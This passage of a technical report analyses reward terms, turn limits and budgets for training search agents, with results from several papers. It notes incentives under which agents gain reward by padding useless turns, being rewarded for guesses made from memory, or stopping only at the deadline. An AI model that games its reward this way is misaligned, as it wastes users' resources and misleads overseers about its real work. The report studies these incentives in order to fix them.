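| Under 10 | −1 + (x / 0.1)² | −0.84 at 4 turns |
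| 10 to 20 | (x − 0.1) / 0.1 | 0.50 at 15 turns |
| 20 to 70 | 1 | 1.00 at 50 turns |
| 70 to 80 | 1 − (x − 0.7) / 0.1 | 0.50 at 75 turns |
| Over 80 | −((x − 0.8) / 0.2)² | −0.25 at 90 turns |

Two right answers after 25 and 60 turns get the same turn score, so standardization has no difference to enlarge, whereas a bell curve would score one higher than the other. The agent also trains with DAPO, which discards groups in which every answer is wrong, so padding has no effect on training for questions the agent always fails.

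On questions that the agent sometimes gets right, unnecessary turns still raise its reward, because the turn score applies to wrong answers too. If the turn score has a weight of 0.1, a wrong answer gains 0.175 when the agent takes 20 turns instead of five. The perfume trajectory, which was right after four turns, would receive 0.916 before the format score, and adding 16 useless turns would raise that to 1.10.

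At the other end, going from 70 turns to 90 lowers the reward by 0.125, so the last 20 turns must raise the chance of a right answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. The Huawei team found that many of the trajectories that overflowed the context did so because of repetitive searches that turned up little, not because of faulty tools. They penalized this behavior instead of excluding all overlong trajectories from training, since some contained useful work.

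The results do not show how much the turn score contributed, because the team did not train a version without it. They compared the finished agent with the model they started from, so the difference also includes the effects of training on recorded examples and the rest of the reward. Accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 61.0% to 70.1%, but the 61.0% comes from the base model's published results. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the team ran both models, accuracy rose from 58.4% to 63.5%.

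The turn counts don't suggest that the score kept the agent within the target range. On BrowseComp, the median stayed at 20 turns, but the 90th percentile rose from 81.0 to 98.8 turns, a count that gets a turn score of −0.88. The team interprets the rise as extra persistence on difficult questions, which fits the unchanged median.

### An allowance above the reference count

Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, give each task its own limit. Their work covers tool use in general, including banking, calendars and file systems, and not search in particular. Each task that calls for tools has a recorded solution, and the reward includes the share of its steps that the agent completes. Extra calls can raise that share by chance, so on its own it encourages the agent to make too many. To counter this, the reward subtracts a penalty once the agent exceeds an allowance:

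allowance = reference calls + half the reference calls, rounded up,

penalty = 0.15 × 0.5 × (calls − allowance) / allowance.

A task with four reference calls has an allowance of six. The seventh call lowers the reward by 0.0125, and a trajectory with 12 calls loses 0.075. Completing one more of four required steps adds 0.125, so ignoring the other parts of the reward, the seventh call is worth making if it has more than a 10% chance of completing another step. The penalty doesn't apply to trajectories with too few calls, since missing steps already lower the reward.

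If the perfume question had a reference count of two, its allowance would be three, and the needless third search would not lower the reward. Under CARE-PO's reference budget, however, even calls within the budget lower the reward unless they find listed evidence.

To test the allowance, Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with one part of the reward changed at a time. They measured the results on three benchmarks of tool use:

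| Version of the reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty for every call above the reference count | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

They report a drop of about nine points without the adaptive allowance, which is the sum of the changes in the last row (−6.6, −3.1 and +0.4). Removing the penalty altogether caused a smaller drop of 5.7 points, summed the same way, so a limit that is too tight may do more harm than no limit.

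This test does isolate the allowance, but it covers only one model. That model's BFCL score also fell by 6.4 points when Abdelaziz and colleagues kept the reward the same but used a different teacher model to generate the training data, so the 6.6-point drop without the extra allowance is weaker evidence than it looks.

### When the range is wrong

A reference count is easy to obtain for a task built around a recorded sequence of calls. A question about the open web has no single correct count, because one page may contain every fact or the agent may have to find each one separately. The designer then has to guess. The following table applies DR-MMSearchAgent's reward to the earlier invented example, with the same target for right and wrong answers, a width of 1.2, and a chance of success that stays at 0.65 after the fourth search:

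| Searches | Chance of a right answer | Expected reward with a target of 1 | Expected reward with a target of 3 | Expected reward with a target of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.481 | 0.414 | 0.410 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.575 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.60 | **0.691** | 0.691 | 0.620 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.673 | **0.748** | 0.648 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.659 | 0.726 | 0.655 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.655 | 0.655 | **0.755** |

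With a target of 1, the agent gets a higher reward by stopping after two searches, even though two more would raise its accuracy from 60% to 65%. With a target of 8, it gets a higher reward by running four useless searches, even if they distract it enough to lower its chance of a right answer to 51%.

A flat range leaves more room for error. If every number of searches from two to six gets the same count score, four searches are again among the best choices, because only correctness matters within the range. But a range wide enough to suit every question would hardly limit searching.

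SearchArt's range doesn't fit all of its own tasks. The recorded trajectories for its synthetic search questions run from 20 to 149 turns, so a lower edge of 20 suits them, but 21% take at least 80 turns, where the turn score is zero or negative. On BrowseComp, about half of the agent's trajectories took 20 turns or fewer, so the lower edge may be too high for many questions outside the training set. Wang, Yan and colleagues similarly trained DR-MMSearchAgent on a mix of 3,602 questions of their own that need at least three reasoning steps and FVQA questions designed for at most two rounds of tool use.

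The higher target for wrong answers also assumes that failures come from searching too little. The magazine trajectory failed after three searches because its queries were nearly identical, and a fourth similar query would not have helped. SearchArt's overlong trajectories show that an agent can also fail after many searches.

Some methods avoid a fixed range. *SAAS* and *LightSearcher* take their reference counts from the agent's own successful attempts, but these counts discourage extra searches without setting a minimum. In *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026), the agent receives a search limit with each question and tracks how many searches remain, so changing the limit doesn't require retraining. *VideoSearcher* (2026) rewards tool use only when the answer is right and penalizes excessive or duplicate searches.

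An agent can also learn to vary its searching without a target. Yan and colleagues trained an agent without a search penalty. On SimpleVQA, an easier set, the share of questions on which it searched fell from 80.5% before training to 74.7% after. On the harder questions in LiveVQA, the share rose from 71.4% to 94.0%. These figures don't measure whether the agent ran the right number of searches on each question.

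## How turn budgets shape exploration

Every search agent in this report was trained with a turn budget, a limit on the length of each trajectory, ranging from four actions in Search-R1 to 200 steps in *KARL*. This limit can change how much an agent searches even if the reward has no term for searching. The effect depends partly on what the training software does with a trajectory that reaches the limit.

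### When the turns run out

Some software forces the model to answer on its last turn. *W&D*, for example, adds a message instructing the model to answer without calling any tools. Other software ends the trajectory at the turn limit and counts it as a failure.

In the earlier invented example, the agent is right 30% of the time without searching and 60% of the time after two searches. Suppose the limit allows two searches and the agent tries a third. If it is then forced to answer, its expected reward is 0.60. If the trajectory ends without an answer, the reward is 0, which is worse than the 0.30 it could expect from guessing at the start.

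An agent can learn to stay within a fixed number of turns, but it can't always tell when it will reach a token limit, because it doesn't know how long the next page will be. If each search carries a risk q of ending the trajectory with no answer and no reward, that risk lowers the optimal number of searches just as Kimi-Researcher's discount does with γ = 1 − q. In the example, the optimal number is therefore three at a 5% risk and two at a 10% risk.

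A forced answer removes this risk, but the limit still penalizes searches whose benefit would come later. If a question takes ten searches and the limit is eight, a promising start gets no more reward than a hopeless one, so training can't favor the promising one.

A designer can also exclude the text of unfinished trajectories from the training update. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for the 10% to 15% of trajectories that exceeded its limit on turns or tokens. Each of these trajectories still received a reward of −0.2, which counted toward the group's average and standard deviation.

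This avoids directly discouraging long trajectories, but it can still favor short ones. Suppose 14 of 16 trajectories end in wrong answers, which earn 0, and the other two run out of turns. Each wrong answer then gets an advantage of about +0.38, so the update makes those answers more likely only because they came before the turn limit.

Leaving unfinished trajectories out still worked better than learning from them as failures. When Zeng and colleagues tried the latter, the average F1 score on four multi-hop question sets fell from 65.0 to 63.1. On WebWalkerQA, whose questions require following links within websites, it fell from 47.4 to 43.2. (The SearchArt team chose to penalize overlong trajectories instead.)

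### Training with room for long searches

*Beyond Ten Turns* (Gao, Fu et al., 2025) argues that a limit of ten turns or fewer keeps an agent from learning complex search strategies. Because a few long trajectories can delay a whole training batch, the paper's system, ASearcher, collects trajectories and updates the model asynchronously. Some of its training trajectories passed 40 tool calls. This shows that an agent trained this way will sometimes use a large budget, but it doesn't separate the effect of the budget from that of the rest of the training.

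A high turn limit helps little if the context fills up first. Kimi-Researcher's context manager keeps important information and discards documents the agent no longer needs. Moonshot AI found that the agent ran 30% more iterations with the context manager than without it, even though its training discounted long trajectories.

In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token context to research questions about images. They set the limit at 25 turns for the first five training steps, 50 for the next ten and 75 for the last ten. They raised it gradually because a weak agent spends many of its extra turns continuing searches that have already gone wrong. Collecting the 512 trajectories for one training step also took longer under the higher limits, averaging 25.3 minutes compared with 14.8 minutes under the 25-turn limit.

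The average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five, but most trajectories must have ended well before using the 75-turn budget. Wrong answers took more calls on average than right ones at every step.

Some questions may still have needed a larger turn budget. On BrowseComp-V³, a set of hard browsing questions that include images, the agent scored 42.3% in validation with 75 turns and 35.7% in the final test with 50. Tai and colleagues don't say how much of this gap came from the extra turns, and other differences between the two evaluations could have contributed.

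The paper also tested a limit of 75 turns from the start. Validation scores were initially close to those of a 25-turn run but then declined, which the paper takes as support for raising the limit gradually. However, a larger model guided the agent's text in this run, apparently throughout, whereas the main run dropped that guidance after five steps. A 25-turn run that kept the guidance for ten steps also declined, so the guidance may have caused the decline in the 75-turn run.

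When the main run's behavior became too uniform, Tai and colleagues gave it another advantage by restarting from an earlier checkpoint with a stronger incentive for varied behavior. They did not train a comparable agent that stayed at 25 or 50 turns, so the separate effect of the 75-turn limit is unknown.

Their reward also penalizes stopping too early. An unsuccessful trajectory with fewer than three tool calls loses 0.10, but the total reward can't fall below 0. A completely wrong answer already earns 0, so the penalty affects only answers that get partial credit.

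### Where four turns did better than 32

Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained Qwen3-8B with limits of 4, 8, 16 and 32 turns. They compared Search-R1 with GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO, all four of which build on GRPO. GiGPO also compares similar steps from different trajectories, and IGPO rewards a search for making the right answer more probable. Tree-GRPO branches trajectories partway through and compares the branches.

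The table gives the average accuracy on five question sets when the limit was the same in training and testing:

| Method | Accuracy, 4 turns | Searching turns used | Accuracy, 32 turns | Searching turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 49.5% | 1.72 | 43.3% | 5.40 |
| GiGPO | 47.2% | 1.62 | 42.3% | 1.41 |
| IGPO | 49.1% | 3.00 | 44.9% | 2.16 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6% | 2.07 | 44.3% | 2.54 |

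Three of the four methods scored about five points higher with four turns, and Tree-GRPO scored about the same. Under the 32-turn limit, the agents left most of the budget unused. The paper's discussion gives an average of about eight turns for two methods and four for the others, but its detailed results show only 1.41 to 5.40.

Search-R1 scored 44.3% with a limit of 8 turns, 37.9% with 16 and 43.3% with 32. Since accuracy did not fall steadily as the limit rose, some of the differences probably come from variation between training runs. Zhao and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that training on long trajectories is unstable. GiGPO's results don't fit that explanation well, since its accuracy fell by almost five points while it searched slightly less.

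More turns at test time did not help either. The agents trained with four turns gained at most 0.3 points when allowed 8, 16 or 32. IGPO's agent averaged 3.00 searching turns under each of these limits. In training, it probably used its fourth turn to answer, so it seems to have learned to search as often as that limit allowed and still used three searching turns when it had more.

Cutting the turn limit at test time could do much more harm. The Search-R1 agent trained with a limit of eight turns averaged 4.00 searching turns, and its accuracy fell from 44.3% to 21.0% when it was tested with a limit of four. Many trajectories probably reached the limit just before answering. If so, forcing an answer would have recovered some of the loss. GiGPO's agent, which searched less, lost almost no accuracy from the same cut.

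Extra searches can also be redundant. On 2,000 separate questions, 40.2% of the documents that IGPO's searches returned had appeared in an earlier search, compared with 4.2% for Search-R1. IGPO averaged 3.00 search turns and 66.1% accuracy on these questions, while Search-R1 averaged 2.00 turns and 64.0%.

An agent can't find evidence that is missing from the collection, however many turns it has. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions. Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, probably often from memory, so training rewarded guesses on questions the agent could not answer by searching. Agents trained on the repaired collection scored 2 to 6 points higher on the same test, a difference as large as the one between 4 and 32 turns. The turn-limit experiments used the repaired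 collection.

### Whether the results conflict

Model size can't explain why Long-MDR's agent used a large budget and Zhao and colleagues' agents didn't, since the models have 9 and 8 billion parameters. The questions, the room for text and the starting models differ much more:

| | Zhao and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues | Tai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Mostly multi-hop, answered from Wikipedia | Multi-hop and open web | Open web, with images |
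| Largest turn limit in training | 32 | 8 | 75 |
| Token limit | 4,096 for the response | 4,096 for the response | 128,000 for the whole context |
| Tokens available per turn at the limit | 128 | 512 | About 1,700 |
| What the model had practiced beforehand | No search examples | Examples with three to eight planned tool calls | Examples averaging about 25 useful rounds |

Raising the search limit adds little for multi-hop questions, which Zhao and colleagues say almost always take fewer than eight searches. They call for harder training data.

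The token limit may matter as much as the turn limit. Zhao and colleagues changed one setting at a time, so their 32-turn runs presumably kept the default limit of 4,096 tokens. An agent that used all 32 turns would then have averaged 128 tokens per turn, which is barely enough for reasoning and a query, and far too little if the search results count as well. Agents may therefore have usually run out of tokens before reaching 32 turns. The token limits in the table cover different things, but that can't explain such a large gap between them.

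Both results can be right. A large turn budget seems useful when the questions need many steps, the context window can hold them, and the agent can already conduct a long search. The experiments don't show which of these conditions matters most, because no one has varied them separately.

### A starting model that rarely searches

An agent can learn from a long search only if it sometimes tries one. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of including more than two searches. A group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one such attempt, whether the limit is eight turns or 80. If the chance per attempt is 20%, the group's chance rises to 97%.

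Zeng and colleagues tried to change this starting point with example trajectories that varied in tool use. The 32-billion-parameter model that produced the examples made only 1.40 tool calls per question on its own, so they gave it a random plan of three to eight calls. Every plan begins with a search, and each later call is equally likely to be a search or a page reading.

The plan alone raised the average to only 2.05 calls, and the model followed its plan 28% of the time. Zeng and colleagues then began each of the model's thoughts with a hint about the next planned action, such as inspecting one of the pages just found. This raised the average to 4.36 calls, and the model followed its plan 77% of the time. They kept only correct, well-formed trajectories and had another model rewrite the thoughts to make the hints sound natural.

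An 8-billion-parameter model learned from these examples and was then trained with GRPO for 80 steps, with at most eight turns per question. A second version learned from ordinary examples first, and a third had no examples. All three made more tool calls as reinforcement learning went on, but the second and third versions started and ended with fewer calls than the first and were less accurate. Rewarding the answer did not make up for starting with fewer calls, at least within 80 steps.

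Other tests suggest that variety matters more than a small change in the limit:

| Training | Multi-hop average | WebWalkerQA | GAIA, best of four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, eight turns | 65.0 | 47.4 | 51.0 |
| Six turns instead of eight | 62.4 | 45.6 | 50.2 |
| Less random sampling during training | 59.2 | 37.5 | 45.5 |
| No hints in the examples | 60.9 | 41.1 | 47.2 |

Cutting the limit from eight turns to six lowered scores by 2.6 points on multi-hop questions and 1.8 on WebWalkerQA. Making the agent's choices less random during training, with the limit still at eight, lowered them by 5.8 and 9.9 points. The hints also made a larger difference on these sets than the two extra turns, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the agent scored 51.1 without hints and 47.5 with them.

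### More turns or more calls per turn

*W&D* measured the effect of the limit at test time, without any training. Its authors ran GPT-5 on the first 100 questions of BrowseComp, told it how many turns remained, and forced an answer at the end. They also controlled how many tool calls it made in each turn:

| Turn limit | Accuracy, one call per turn | Accuracy, three calls per turn | Accuracy, eight calls per turn |
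|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 48% | 56% |
| 25 | 55% | 68% | 67% |
| 50 | 60% | 66% | 65% |
| 100 | 66% | 68% | 63% |
| 150 | 70% | 73% | – |

Without tools, accuracy was 8%. With one call per turn, accuracy rose until the budget reached 150 turns, and it was 67% at 300. A capable model on hard web questions can therefore benefit from a far larger budget than Zhao and colleagues' agents could use. With three calls per turn, most of the gain came by 25 turns. Each result has a standard error of nearly five points, so the differences among the larger budgets in that column mean little.

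Extra calls in the same turn can't fully replace extra turns. When allowed ten turns with up to three calls in each, the model made about 25 calls and scored 48%. When allowed 25 turns with one call in each, it made about 19 calls and scored 55%. The gap is small for 100 questions, but it is expected when a later query depends on an earlier result, as in the perfume trajectory.

Under the 100-turn limit, making three parallel calls per turn instead of one cut the cost of 100 questions from $102.50 to $65.70 and the average time per question from about 25 minutes to 15. In Long-MDR, Tai and colleagues ruled out these savings by giving no reward to any trajectory with more than one call in a turn.

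Some of the benefit came from redundancy. In one case, a page-reading tool failed to retrieve a document about tuition at Virginia Tech and returned a made-up answer. The agent accepted this answer when it made single calls, but when it made parallel calls, it requested the same information several times, got inconsistent answers and looked elsewhere. A reward that penalizes every repeated request would discourage this check.

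The paper also tested changing the number of calls per turn as the search went on. Accuracy was 74% with three calls per turn for the first 25 turns, then two, then one, compared with 68% for three calls throughout and 63% for a schedule that started with one. The paper concludes that an agent should explore broadly first. But trajectories under the decreasing schedule averaged only 23.5 turns, so many ended before the number of calls changed, and the six-point lead over a constant three calls may be due to chance.

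A larger budget does not help every model. *K-BROWSECOMP* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of hard web questions about Korean subjects and normally allows ten search calls. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the limit to 20 changed accuracy from 29% to 28% for Gemma-4-31B and from 12% to 16% for the 236-billion-parameter K-EXAONE. Neither change is clearly different from zero. Switching search engines lowered Gemma's accuracy much more, from 29% to 17%.

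Most models also made more calls when they failed. GPT-5.5 averaged 7.09 calls on the questions it got right and 9.21 on those it got wrong. Lee and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove ten calls were enough, since hard questions could cause both more calls and more failures.

The paper's examples show why extra calls may not help. One question required the agent to identify a television drama and then find a song from it. The agent searched for the song first, settled on the wrong drama, and then looked for evidence only within that drama. More searches like these would not have found the answer. The Korean model A.X-4.0 had a different problem, averaging only 1.43 calls on the questions it got wrong, far below the limit.

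### Agents that wait for the deadline

A designer can also tell the agent its budget and let it plan. Whether this works depends on whether the agent uses the budget to choose worthwhile searches or only to tell when it has to stop.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* separates these possibilities with a search tool that sometimes fails, returning a paragraph about a different question for all or part of a trajectory. Each model was asked whether each result was useful, on a copy of the conversation so that the question would not affect its behavior. When the tool was failing, the models called its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B gave an answer on only 1 of 292 questions.

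To test whether stopping follows the evidence, the authors compared decisions made at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if only the latest results were useless).

Δ is positive if the agent stops because useless results have accumulated, zero if its decision to stop depends only on how many turns it has used, and negative if it is more likely to stop when it found something useful earlier.

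Stating the budget of eight actions did not make Δ positive for any of the four open models. For the three smaller models, Δ was between −0.10 and −0.20. When the tool kept failing, these models gave 51% to 79% of their answers on the last action, which explains why they simply answered later when the budget doubled. Qwen3-32B answered earlier, around the sixth action, but its Δ was 0.00.

Stating the budget still helped, because an agent that knows its turn limit is less likely to run out of turns before finishing. The average success rate across six patterns of tool failure rose from 19.2% to 32.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 50.9% to 58.1% for Qwen3-32B. Also stating a penalty of 0.05 per call in the prompt brought no further improvement.

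A rule in the software did make agents stop based on the evidence. After five useless results in a row, it removed every option except answering. Δ rose to at least +0.33 for all four models, and doubling the budget did not change when they answered. With the rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly on 114 of the 284 questions where the tool kept failing long enough to trigger it. Without the rule, it answered only one of them at that point. The threshold of five suits this test because a tool that recovers does so after at most three failures. A real search engine might need a different threshold.

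Reinforcement learning had not taught Search-R1 to decide when to stop searching based on the evidence either. When the search tool kept failing, Search-R1 answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and searched until its budget ran out on 45%. This isn't surprising, because its training had never included a tool that stopped working.

### Training one agent for many budgets

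*One Policy, Any Budget* trains an agent, AnySearch, under limits of one to five searches. For the first 100 steps, the limit falls from five to one, and the software shows the agent before every turn how many searches remain. For the next 400 steps, it shows only the total at the start. The software then chooses limits at random, giving more weight to those under which the agent does worst, so a limit of one comes up about 29% of the time and five about 12%.

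The reward is

0.5 × correctness + 0.15 × format + 0.05 × length score + w × savings,

where the length score penalizes very long responses. The weight w rises with the group's success:

w = 0.3 × share of the group's answers that are right.

For a right answer that used N of B searches,

savings = (B − N) / B × (1 − (N − N_min) / (N_max − N_min)),

where N_min and N_max are the fewest and most searches among the group's right answers. A wrong answer has savings of 0. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero when the right answers all used the same number.)

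Suppose the limit is five and three of five attempts are right, after one, two and three searches. The weight is 0.18, and the savings term adds 0.144, 0.054 and 0 to their respective rewards. If only one attempt is right, after three searches, the weight falls to 0.06 and the savings term adds 0.024. The reward therefore encourages fewer searches mainly on questions the agent already answers well, which limits the incentive to guess on hard ones. If every answer in a group is right, GRPO's standardization largely cancels the weight, as it does with other small search penalties.

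With a limit of five searches, a 7-billion-parameter AnySearch agent averaged 43.1% accuracy on seven question sets, compared with 39.7% for Search-R1 and 40.3% for StepSearch, which rewards individual search steps. The agent's accuracy kept rising at limits not used in training. On Bamboogle, it rose from about 40% with five searches to about 42% with eight, but Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the gain is two or three answers.

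The authors tested the savings term on 2WikiMultiHopQA with a 4-billion-parameter model. They report accuracy and correct answers per search, and dividing one by the other gives the searches per question:

| Weight on savings | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the group's success | 37.5% | 1.10 |
| Fixed at 0.15 | 36.6% | 1.10 |
| Fixed at 0.30 | 35.4% | 1.08 |
| None | 34.8% | 1.54 |

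All three savings terms reduced searching by about the same amount, so the variable weight differed in its effect on accuracy. It is less clear why rewarding the agent for saving searches raised accuracy at all. The agent may have retrieved fewer distracting passages, but the results could also reflect differences between training runs.

Premature stopping was rare in this comparison. AnySearch missed 77 questions that the agent without a savings term answered correctly, and it had searches left on only 41 of them. It correctly answered 417 questions that the other agent missed. CARE-PO lets a user ask for low or high effort, but AnySearch takes an exact limit, so the user has to know roughly how many searches a question needs.

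The formula encourages AnySearch to search more when its limit is higher, whether or not more searches are needed to answer the question. Leaving aside the comparison with other attempts, each search lowers the reward for a right answer by w / B, the weight divided by the limit. At the maximum weight, this penalty is 0.30 with a limit of one and 0.06 with a limit of five.

One of the paper's examples shows the benefit and the waste of extra searches. The question asks when the people who captured Malakoff, a fortress in the Crimean War, came to the region where Philipsburg is located. With a limit of six, Search-R1 stopped after two searches and answered 1631, the year the Dutch founded the town. AnySearch ran a third search, which showed that the French had settled there by 1625, and then a fourth that only confirmed the date. The paper doesn't report a test of AnySearch with a failing search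 tool, so it's unclear whether it would abandon a useless search early or continue to the limit.
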